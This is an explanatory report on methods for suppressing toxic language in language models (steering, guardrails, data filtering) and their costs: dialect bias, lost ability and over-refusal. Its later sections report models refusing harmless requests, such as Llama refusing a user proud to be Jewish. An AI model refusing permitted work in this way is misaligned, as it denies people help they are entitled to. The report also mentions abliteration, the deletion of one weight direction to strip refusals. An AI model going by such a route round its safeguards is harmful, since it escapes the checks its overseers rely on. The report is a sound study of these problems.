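To find a direction for steering, researchers can run toxic and civil examples through the model, average the activations for each group, and subtract the civil average from the toxic one. Suppose the activations were only two numbers, averaging (4, 1) for toxic text and (1, 2) for civil text. The toxicity direction *v* is then (3, −1). If the current activations are (3, 2), subtracting half of *v* gives (1.5, 2.5), which is much closer to the civil average. In general, steering replaces the activations *x* with *x* − α*v*, and a larger α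 gives stronger steering.

The direction can also come from the weights of a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate toxic from civil activations. Yang and colleagues compared this kind of steering with DPO. The table shows average Detoxify scores on the 1,199 provocative prompts.

| Model | No intervention | Steering | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 |
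| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.191 |

DPO did better on every model, though only slightly on Gemma. Both methods more than doubled Llama's perplexity, so neither came free.

A single direction is crude because toxic language takes many forms. *CausalDetox* (2026) describes a method that builds a separate direction for each prompt from the most similar toxic and civil examples. Other methods steer only when the context requires it. In *GAPS* (2026), Gemma 3 4B kept substantially more of its MMLU score with this conditional steering than with constant steering at the same level of toxicity, but the choice made little difference for a smaller Qwen model.

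Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, found more specific directions with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. It computes

*h* = *f*(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) and *x̂* = *W*₂*h* + *b*₂,

where *h* has many more entries than *x*, but nearly all of them are zero at any moment, and *x̂* is a reconstruction of *x*. The function *f* sets negative values to zero. Each entry of *h* is called a feature, and ideally it corresponds to one recognisable concept. The columns of *W*₂ are the directions that go with the features. The team ran profane and derogatory words through the model, noted which features responded most, and discarded irrelevant ones by hand. They then subtracted the directions of the remaining features from the activations.

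At its strongest, this steering lowered Gemma 2 2B's average score to 0.11 on the same prompts, with little loss of fluency. GPT-2 Small's toxicity fell almost to zero, but nearly everything it wrote was incoherent. Its scores on seven standard benchmarks still hardly changed, and the largest drop was about 6%. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a model can pick the right answer from a list, so they didn't detect the incoherence. Stable benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a model still writes well after suppression. Steering GPT-2 only when a toxic feature was active preserved its fluency much better but removed less toxicity.

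When Goyal and colleagues used a dictionary of 65,000 features for Gemma instead of 16,000, the concept of toxicity split across several narrower features, and steering with any one of them worked less well. Adding their directions together restored most of the lost effectiveness.

The team also asked a steered version of Gemma questions such as why racial slurs are harmful. Its answers were much like the normal version's, but with some of the offensive words masked or altered. Goyal and colleagues call this the ideal outcome. That may be true for a general assistant, but a moderator who asked for examples of slurs would get an explanation without the examples. Because the team found the features with a list of crude words, the method may also do little about contempt expressed in polite language.

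### Guardrails and their thresholds

*OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a guardrail in which a second language model reads the prompt or reply and assigns a score to each of the words "safe" and "unsafe". Softmax converts these scores to a probability *p* that the text is unsafe, and the system blocks the text if *p* reaches a set threshold. If "unsafe" scores one point higher than "safe", *p* is 0.73, so the system blocks the text at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

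*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two methods to choose the threshold. Suppose three toxic texts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and four harmless ones score 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The first method maximises the share of toxic texts blocked plus the share of harmless texts allowed. This gives a threshold of 0.8, which blocks two of the toxic texts and none of the harmless ones. The second method sets the threshold at the lowest score of any text known to be harmful, in this case 0.3, which blocks all three toxic texts and two harmless ones. It guarantees no misses, but only among the examples the developer already has.

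Researchers usually summarise a guardrail's accuracy with the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Precision, *P*, is the share of blocked texts that are toxic, and recall, *R*, is the share of toxic texts that the guardrail blocks. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports a recall of 89.5% and a precision of 54% for a small classifier on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts to a chatbot. The classifier's F1 was therefore 67%, and choosing a better threshold raised it to 75% without retraining.

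ToxicChat is difficult for larger guardrails too. The 4-billion-parameter version of HaloGuard, released in July 2026, averages 92.1% across seven benchmarks but scores 84.5% on ToxicChat, its worst result. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) attributes this to heavy overlap between harmless phrasing, abuse, and discussion of forbidden subjects.

Some of the apparent errors are really disagreements about definitions. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guardrail from the Chinese company Alibaba that can label a text "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. To find controversial examples, the team trained some classifiers to be strict and others to be lenient, and applied the label where they disagreed. The guardrail blocks controversial texts in strict mode and allows them in loose mode. On ToxicChat, the largest version has an F1 of 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode.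 On Aegis, another collection, it does better in strict mode, with 91.4% against 76.0% in loose mode. The guardrail is the same in both tests, so the collections must use different definitions of unsafe text.

Qwen Team needed unsafe replies to train the guardrail, but post-trained models rarely produced them, so it used a base model, which can still be abusive, to write them. A separate version checks each token as it appears, so it can stop a reply before the user has read all of it.

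OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, has no fixed definition of toxic language. The operator writes the rules and the model reasons from them about each text, an approach that OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls "bring-your-own-policy". With a short handwritten policy, the model scored about 80% on ToxicChat. When it had to apply several policies at once, the larger version got every label right for only 46% of texts. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every text takes too much computing. In its own similar system, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select the texts that need closer examination.

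### Filtering data compared with constraining outputs

| | Filtering training data | Constraining outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One pass over the corpus, but any change of rule requires a new model | A single round of post-training, or extra work on every answer for guardrails and most controlled decoding |
| Reversibility | Only by training on the missing text | Immediate for guardrails, decoding and steering; more training for post-training |
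| Precision | Depends on the text alone | Can take the request into account |
| Durability in open-weight models | Good for rare knowledge, doubtful for rudeness | Poor: users can leave out a guardrail, and fine-tuning can undo post-training |
| Variation by user | None | Possible, by changing the instructions, policy, threshold or steering strength |
| Visibility to outsiders | Low unless the developer publishes the corpus and the filter | Refusals are obvious, but steering and altered word choices are not |

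Better technology could partly close the gap in precision. Filtering single tokens spares more of the surrounding text, and Rathi and Radford found that it can work despite labeling mistakes if pretraining uses enough compute. However, even a perfect label can't show who will read the text or why.

Durability is the best argument for filtering. A guardrail is separate software, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without one. Filtering the training data leaves no separate component to remove. In one experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, a strict filter lowered average scores on general-knowledge tests by less than one percentage point. But that filter was designed to remove biological knowledge, whereas anyone who wants to make a model rude can find suitable training text on a public forum.

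Outsiders can check post-training more easily than filtering, at least when a developer releases both the base and post-trained versions of a model. Hawkins and colleagues could measure the effects of Google's and Meta's post-training, but not Microsoft's, because Microsoft had not released base versions of its Phi models. They would have needed the original corpus to find out what a filter removed. Developers can also hide output constraints, and Ball and Hackemann note that companies often keep the system prompt secret.

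The tutor is the easiest of the five cases for every method. Nobody wants the pupil insulted, so an output guardrail can block any insult and have the model regenerate the reply, without inferring anyone's intentions. Post-training already makes such insults rare, and a filtered corpus may help a little.

The man who wants a roast and the novelist writing a bigot's dialogue need a system that considers their requests. Constant steering would weaken the jokes and the dialogue along with real abuse, and a guardrail that checks only the output could block the jokes and the dialogue. Post-training can teach a model to recognise such requests, and a guardrail that checks the prompt together with the reply can apply a policy that allows them.

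The moderator needs a model that can recognise slurs and write them. Heavy filtering weakens a model's ability to recognise abuse, as the previous section described, and steering may mask the words the moderator asked for. A post-trained model can do the job if its rules permit it, and so can a guardrail if the moderator only needs to classify messages.

Every method has limits when a user wants to harass someone. Filtering the training corpus affects novelists and harassers alike. A post-trained model or a prompt guardrail can refuse a user who says the message is for a former partner, but if the same user claims to be writing a novel, a single request may contain no sign that this is a lie. A request for 500 messages to the same named person would be more revealing, but only a company that hosts the model is in a position to notice it.

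## What suppression costs the groups it is meant to protect

Every method of suppression needs a way to tell toxic text from harmless text, usually a word list, a classifier or human ratings. Critics argue that these tools mistake the names of minority groups, and features of some minority dialects, for signs of abuse. Suppression then removes harmless text by and about the people who are most often abused. If the critics are right, a model might insult a gay teenager less often but also avoid the subject of being gay.

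The critics claim that classifiers' mistakes fall mainly on certain groups. Testing this claim requires comparing error rates between groups, because a filter that wrongly deleted 5% of everybody's harmless text would be wasteful but even-handed.

### How harmless words come to look toxic

Suppose a classifier learns from 1,000 comments. The word "Muslim" appears in 100 of them, and 60 of those are abusive, because people who abuse Muslims tend to name them. Of the other 900 comments, 90 are abusive. The classifier then scores the sentence "My neighbour is Muslim". The other words in the sentence are equally common in abusive and harmless comments, so the score depends only on "Muslim" and comes out at 0.6. "My neighbour is a baker" scores 0.1, the rate of abuse in comments without the word "Muslim". A filter that deletes anything scoring above 0.5 deletes the sentence about the Muslim neighbour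 and keeps the one about the baker.

This correlation is spurious because the word predicts abuse in the training data but doesn't make a sentence abusive. Every label in the example is correct. The problem comes from which comments the developer collected, so more data can fix it. With another 900 harmless comments about Muslims, the abusive share would fall to 60 in 1,000, or 6%.

Wrong labels are harder to fix. Suppose 10 of 100 tweets in African-American English are abusive, but raters who don't know the dialect also label 30 harmless ones as offensive. The classifier learns that 40% of such tweets are offensive. Having the same raters label more tweets would repeat the error, and testing the classifier against their labels would make it look accurate.

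### Dialect and the raters

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two widely used collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled, one with about 25,000 tweets and the other with about 100,000. They used a program based on 60 million tweets and US census data to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African-American English. The higher the likelihood, the more often workers had called the tweet offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller collection) or abusive (0.35 in the larger one).

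The team then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The one trained on the larger collection wrongly flagged 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. These figures may understate the problem, because the workers' labels determined which tweets counted as inoffensive. If workers mistook a friendly greeting for an insult, the classifier was scored as correct when it made the same mistake.

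A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed all this. The classifier trained on the smaller collection correctly classified 94.3% of the tweets in African-American English but only 87.5% of those in white-aligned English. Together with the error rate of 46.3%, this implies that workers labelled at least 87% of the African-American English tweets as offensive, so a classifier could achieve high accuracy on them by flagging nearly all of them.

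On a separate set of tweets from people who had reported their own race, the same classifier flagged tweets by African-American users 1.5 times as often as tweets by white users. This comparison avoids guessing anyone's dialect but, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, it assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) independently reports bias against African-American English in classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data.

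Perspective made similar mistakes. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although in African-American English the second is an ordinary way of saying the first.

### What a blocklist deleted

Word lists avoid the errors of human raters, but they can be just as uneven. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the web corpus C4 with a version made without its blocklist, which was originally written to keep obscene words out of a search engine's suggestions. The blocklist had removed 30 million of 395 million documents. Those documents contained 21% of the text, presumably because longer documents are more likely to include a listed word.

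C4's blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African-American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The blocklist explains only part of why African-American English is so rare in C4. The dialect made up about 0.11% of the web pages that C4's developers had collected and cleaned, and the blocklist reduced that share to 0.07%. The program that identified dialects was trained on tweets, so it may misjudge longer documents.

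Among the identity words that Dodge and colleagues checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear in deleted documents. The team read a sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the sample was therefore the kind of material the blocklist was meant to remove, but the blocklist also deleted harmless discussions of same-sex marriage and dating. In a larger sample of deleted documents on all subjects, only 31% were mainly sexual, and the rest included material on medicine, law and politics.

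### What happened to detoxified models

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested whether biased labels also affect what a model writes. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 Medium: extra training on civil comments, PPLM, an output filter that chose the least toxic of ten attempts, and GeDi, which adjusts word probabilities with a smaller helper model, much as DExperts does. All four relied on the same labelled comments.

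The team then measured perplexity on harmless tweets in African-American English, translations of those tweets into white-aligned English, and harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on the translations, and that ratio rose to nearly 400 as the team increased GeDi's strength. At that ratio, the model is close to useless for the dialect, but the figure comes from an extreme setting, and GeDi's usual setting was so strong that the team avoided it in their main comparison.

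Crowd workers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets with the original model's. All four methods reduced toxicity, but when the tweet was in African-American English, writing quality fell more and the models were especially likely to change the subject. One tweet, written in both African-American and white-aligned English, described confronting a man who had disrespected a woman. After extra training on civil comments, the model stayed roughly on the subject in the white-aligned version but continued the African-American English version with "in a dress because I'm in my 60s".

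Training on comments and testing on tweets probably caused some of the damage, but that mismatch affected both dialects. Welbl and colleagues found a similar bias in a larger model trained on filtered text, so the finding is not limited to one method. However, these models are small and old by current standards, and newer ones may handle the dialect well enough that suppression does less damage.

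Xu and colleagues warn that people who speak African-American English may have to switch to white-aligned English to get good answers. They also cite Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) audits seven tools. Four are filters for training data: a list of slurs from Hatebase, the blocklist that C4's developers used (here called Shutterstock), a toxicity classifier from the open corpus Dolma, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The other three are guardrails from organisations on three continents: Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard.

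The team ran the tools on sentences from about 103,000 English documents in Common Crawl. They identified mentions of gender and regional origin by matching terms and looking up named people in Wikidata, an open database. The table shows the percentage of sentences in each group that each tool flagged.

| Tool | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
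| Shutterstock | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The blocklist and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. The other three filters did not, despite the paper's conclusion that all the tools over-flag marginalised groups. Hatebase flagged fewer transgender mentions because its list omits slurs against transgender people, which fails to protect them in a different way.

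The table's percentages cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they don't show that the blocklist deletes three-quarters of all sentences about transgender people. Counting only flagged sentences can create a gap between groups even when a filter treats them equally. Suppose the blocklist flags 30 of every 1,000 sentences about each group, and the other filters flag another 32 about cisgender people but only 9 about transgender people. The blocklist's share is then 30 out of 62, or 48%, for cisgender people and 30 out of 39, or 77%, for transgender people. These shares nearly match the audit's figures, even though the blocklist removes the same proportion of text about both groups. The audit's rates don't show whether this happened, so they are weak evidence about how much more text about transgender people is lost.

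Mentions of Central America have the highest flagging rates in the audit. The blocklist flagged 99.3% of them and Llama Guard 95.9%, while Hatebase flagged 0.2%. Results this uniform could come from a large batch of similar pages, such as advertisements, rather than a general bias against the region.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) measured the share of all mentions of named people that each filter would remove from samples of Common Crawl. The Shutterstock blocklist removed 2.3% of mentions of Western men and 4.2% of mentions of Western women. For men and women from formerly colonised countries or minorities, the figures were 1.6% and 3.0%. The toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of the mentions of any group, and Perspective, at a threshold of 0.8, removed between 0.11% and 0.13%.

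These results confirm that the blocklist affects women more than men, but they don't show a simple bias against people from outside the West. Part of the gap reflects the list's purpose, since the most commonly removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. Because the study counts only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, it can't measure the loss of ordinary people's writing.

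#### What two readers would have kept

For the June audit, Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters had flagged and 91.3% of the text that guardrails had flagged. One example was a film review that described an African-American drag queen as a compelling character.

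These percentages don't measure how often the tools err in ordinary use, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, where at least one tool was likely to be wrong. Two students are also very few to represent human judgement, and their agreement with each other was 0.46 on the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The guardrails were given isolated sentences from the web, whereas in a chatbot they would usually have the rest of the conversation.

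The students' reasons show that much of the disagreement had little to do with identity. They most often wanted to keep text because it contained practical information (76 sentences) or a political view (54), and less often because it represented a group (37). Some of their choices are also debatable. They recommended keeping an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, partly so that sex workers would remain visible in the training data, but marked similar advertisements for removal for treating women as commodities. Deleting all of these advertisements would not obviously be a mistake.

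### Polite models with covert prejudice

Suppression can also fail a group by removing only the most visible signs of prejudice. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, using a technique from sociolinguistics in which people judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. The team gave 12 versions of language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African-American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race in the prompts. One tweet began, "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began with "I am so happy".

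For each adjective *x*, the comparison comes down to the average of

log [*P*(*x* | *t*ₐ) / *P*(*x* | *t*ₛ)],

where *t*ₐ and *t*ₛ are the two versions of a tweet and *P* is the probability that the model describes the speaker as *x*. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the African-American English version and 0.001 after the standard one, the value is log 2, or 0.69. A positive value means the model associates the word more with African-American English.

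When the team asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the words the models most strongly associated with them were all positive, such as "brilliant", but the words most strongly associated with African American English were all negative, such as "lazy". These negative associations were less favourable than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in a series of surveys of Americans since 1933. Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text suggested that a general bias against nonstandard writing couldn't explain the result.

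The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African-American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they sentenced 27.7% of the African-American English users to death rather than life imprisonment, compared with 22.8% of the standard English users. No court decides cases this way, but the models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and judged them less intelligent.

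Hofmann and colleagues measured the effect of post-training by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the words linked directly to African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For the words linked to African American English, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. As the paper says, this training widened the gap between overt and covert prejudice, but it did so by making the overt stereotypes more favourable. There is no clear evidence that the covert ones got worse. A developer who tests only for overt racism may therefore conclude that the problem is solved.

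Suppression might keep the tutor in the earlier test cases from ever calling a pupil stupid, but the tutor might still underestimate a pupil who writes in African-American English and give that pupil easier work.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found similar bias in newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series. The models rated each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When they saw one tweet at a time, they rated the standard versions higher on nearly every trait. The differences were moderate for articulateness and negligible for determination. When the models saw both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants, the gaps generally widened, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3.

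The models rated the tweets instead of the people who wrote them, so this is not an exact replication. Ratings such as "informal" or "unpolished" could be fair descriptions of a tweet rather than judgments of its author, but that explanation works less well for traits such as laziness and stupidity.

Evidence also conflicts on whether models still show overt prejudice. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same general technique on later models and found that all of them associated African Americans with unfavourable traits even when the prompt named the group. Post-training may itself carry dialect bias into a model. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found bias against African American language in reward models, some of which reversed their preference between two answers when the dialect changed.

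### Whether better methods can avoid the damage

Defenders of suppression reply that these are faults of crude tools, and that classifiers could take more context into account. The best evidence for this is an experiment in which Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge 1,351 tweets. Without context, workers said that 42.5% of the tweets in African-American English could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% for workers who were told the dialect, and 30.1% for those who were also asked to consider the author's likely race. Better instructions can evidently improve the labels, but about three-quarters of the workers were white, some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and the team did not train a new classifier on the improved labels.

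Naming the dialect of each tweet may not help models as it helped people. When Kondapally and colleagues tried it, bias increased in the side-by-side comparisons for two of the three models. They also trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same rating. This narrowed the gap for about half the traits and widened it for others when the model rated one tweet at a time. The results were inconsistent when it rated the tweets together.

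Commercial tools that take context into account still flag acceptable speech and miss hate speech. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports an audit of five moderation services with more than 5 million queries. The services relied heavily on words such as "black" to detect hate speech. They wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech, but missed implicit hate that named no group, especially hate against LGBTQ+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did somewhat better than the others.

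Reclaimed slurs may remain hard for any classifier to judge. Whether such a word is an insult can depend on the speaker's race or sexuality, which a service usually doesn't know and couldn't find out without intruding on users' privacy. Members of a group also disagree about these words, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) concludes that automated moderation doesn't capture the variety of their attitudes.

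Another reply is that developers can label toxic text instead of deleting it. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Meta's Llama 3 team detected toxic text without removing it and used the results later in development. Labelling keeps harmless text about minorities in the corpus, but the labels can still be biased. If they mark African-American English as toxic, a model told to write civil text will avoid the dialect, much as GPT-2 did under GeDi. Xu and colleagues predicted this problem for models that write according to a label, but did not test it. The labelling experiments described earlier measured harmful output but not how well the models served different groups.

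Few developers seem to check whether their filters harm minorities. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and their training data and found few attempts to reduce this harm. One exception was the Dolma team, which tested its toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

Defenders of suppression can still reply that minorities have the most to gain from it, because they receive much of the abuse. Sap and colleagues accept that minorities are frequent targets, and this abuse is also one reason classifiers learn to associate identity words with toxicity. A gay user might reasonably accept a model that is sometimes too cautious about gay subjects if it also produces far fewer slurs. But developers can often avoid this trade-off. The tutor's insult, for example, contains no identity word and no dialect, so a developer can block it without restricting what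 the model says about anyone's religion or sexuality.

A group's exposure to abuse does not show that a particular filter helps it. The services in *Lost in Moderation* blocked harmless speech about LGBTQ+ people and let veiled attacks on them through. A fair test would count how much abuse a measure prevents and how much harmless speech it removes for each group, and ask members of the group to judge both. None of these studies does that for a language model.

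## What suppression costs in ability, refusals and labour

Suppression has some drawbacks for everyone who uses a model, and for the people who read abuse all day to train classifiers to detect it. Critics who say that suppression wastes capacity may mean any of four things, one of which is an argument for suppression.

| What is wasted | Which side the complaint supports |
|---|---|
| Parameters and computing spent on learning abusive text | Supporters of training-data filtering |
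| Parameters and training spent on avoiding abuse | Opponents of output constraints |
| Useful abilities that the model loses | Opponents of whichever measure causes the loss |
| People's time, money and health | Opponents, unless suppression spares other people more |

Learning abusive text wastes little compute or model capacity. Pages that promote hatred or violence make up about 0.3% of ordinary cleaned web corpora, so deleting them all would save roughly 0.3% of pretraining compute, minus the work of finding them. Li and colleagues' model trained on 10% 4chan data predicted text almost as well as the one trained on none, so even a large amount of abuse takes up little capacity.

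Suppressing abuse takes up little of a model's capacity. Post-training adds no parameters and mostly changes the existing ones by tiny amounts. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses a technique called abliteration, which removes a model's refusals by deleting a single direction from its weights and leaves most of its abilities intact. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models studied, represents each token with 8,192 numbers, so one direction is about 0.01% of the space. Refusals may well depend on other parts of the model too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, says that some refusal behaviour is localised, but that this doesn't make safety as a whole an added-on filter. Still, nobody has found a large block of parameters that suppression keeps from better use. The complaint against suppression therefore has to rest on what models can no longer do, or on what people go through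 to make them civil.

### The alignment tax

The loss of general ability caused by safety training is known as the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

Δ = Φ(θ₀) − Φ(θ₁),

where Φ is a model's score on a set of general tests, θ₀ stands for its parameters before safety training, and θ₁ for its parameters afterwards. If a model scores 70 before and 68 after, the tax is 2 points. A negative tax means that the model improved.

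The term became common as developers began training models on human feedback. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues at Anthropic found that modest measures, such as a prompt containing examples of helpful and harmless conversations, did not make large models worse. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions and found that the resulting model, InstructGPT, was worse than GPT-3 at answering questions about a passage and at translating French into English. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the new training greatly reduced these losses. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same year that training on human feedback lowered the test scores of small models but not those of their largest ones.

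Recent measurements vary just as much. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a method with an adjustable alignment strength and gives test scores for two models at strengths of 0 and 2. The table shows the tax in points.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| General knowledge in Chinese (CMMLU) | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 2.3 | 16.7 |
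| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | −6.8 | −4.7 |

Llama lost only a little reasoning ability, but Qwen's mathematics score fell from 82.2 to 65.5, a larger drop than the slight loss the paper describes. Both models became more truthful, probably because the training rewarded honesty as well as harmlessness.

*QA-LIGN* (2025) reports a gain on the same mathematics test. After safety training with a reward broken down into many specific questions, the model scored about 4% higher than the uncensored version it started from and did at least as well on two tests of science and common sense. The 17-point loss in mathematics is therefore a fault of one method on one model, which a developer can look for and fix.

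*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a sacrifice that safety training "will inevitably" cause. It cites work by Huang and colleagues in which the safety dataset that improved a reasoning model's safety more also reduced its abilities more. But defining the loss as inevitable doesn't show that it is, and *QA-LIGN* is a counterexample. *EvalSafetyGap* more sensibly concludes that developers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall as the other rises.

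It is also hard to tell how much of any tax comes from suppressing toxic language. Post-training usually teaches a model to follow instructions, admit ignorance, refuse to help with weapons and avoid insults, and the subtraction in the formula counts the whole change as the effect of "safety". *Who Pays More for Safety?* makes a narrower comparison, between four large models and copies with their refusals removed. This separates the effect of refusals from that of other post-training, but does not separate refusals about abuse from refusals about bombs. If removing the refusals also damages the copies a little, the comparison will understate the tax.

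The few measurements of toxicity suppression alone, described earlier, mostly show small losses in ability when suppression is moderate. Even heavy filtering of training data lowered question-answering scores by only a few per cent. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep any loss small. Tice and colleagues point out that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to add and does little damage to general ability. Their own method, adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training data, had only a marginal effect on general ability.

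### Harmless requests refused

A model can keep all its knowledge and still be useless to someone whose request it refuses. Two tests of over-refusal have become standard. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). It also has 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording, so a model can't get a good score by answering everything. OR-Bench, published the same year, has about 80,000 prompts. To make them, Cui and colleagues had a language model write toxic requests and rewrite them as harmless ones that still looked suspicious, then had other models remove any that were actually harmful.

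*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) ran both tests, along with two collections of text about social groups, on 21 open-weight models. Two of the larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, also classified each reply as a refusal, safe help or unsafe help. These are some of the results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts that got an unsafe reply |
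|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen rarely refused harmless prompts and rarely complied with toxic ones. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly at both. Llama refused a user who wanted help creating a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech, and another who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish. On XSTest, Llama refused 4.2% of the harmless prompts and Qwen refused 0.4%.

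Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two kinds of failure was −0.03, and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about how easily it will produce harmful text. With so few models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.46 and 0.41. Comparing models also can't show what happens when a developer makes one model stricter. One doctor may miss fewer illnesses than another and also raise fewer false alarms, yet either would raise more false alarms by treating every cough as pneumonia. The results do show that a developer can reduce both failures at once, because Qwen's developers did better than most on both.

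OR-Bench uses harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious, so a model's over-refusal rate on it is not the share of ordinary requests the model refuses. If 1 in 100 of a service's harmless requests resembled these prompts, and Llama 3 8B refused none of the others, it would wrongly refuse about 0.1% of harmless requests. That is still a thousand refusals for every million harmless requests, and they would mostly affect people who work with difficult subjects.

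These models are small or a few generations old, and all are open-weight, so the audit does not show how often the leading assistants refuse harmless requests about abuse. *RefusalBench* (2026) includes some of the closed models that were current in the spring of 2026, but tests them on biological research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97% of the prompts, including 55 of 60 attempts at benign ones, while Mistral Large 3 refused fewer than 1%. Claude's refusals probably reflect deliberate caution about biological weapons, so the 97% rate cannot be assumed to apply to insults. It does show that a leading developer may accept a very high rate of over-refusal when it considers a danger serious enough. Rates also depended heavily on how the benchmark framed the prompts. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% in the baseline version and 87% under another framing.

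### Harmless replies blocked for each insult stopped

When abuse is rare, even a guardrail with a low false-alarm rate can block many more harmless replies than abusive ones. In an invented example, a model writes a million replies, of which 200 are abusive. A guardrail catches 95% of the abusive replies and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops 190 abusive replies and blocks 4,999 harmless ones, or about 26 for each abusive reply it stops. The guardrail classifies about 99.5% of all replies correctly, but fewer than 4% of the replies it blocks are abusive.

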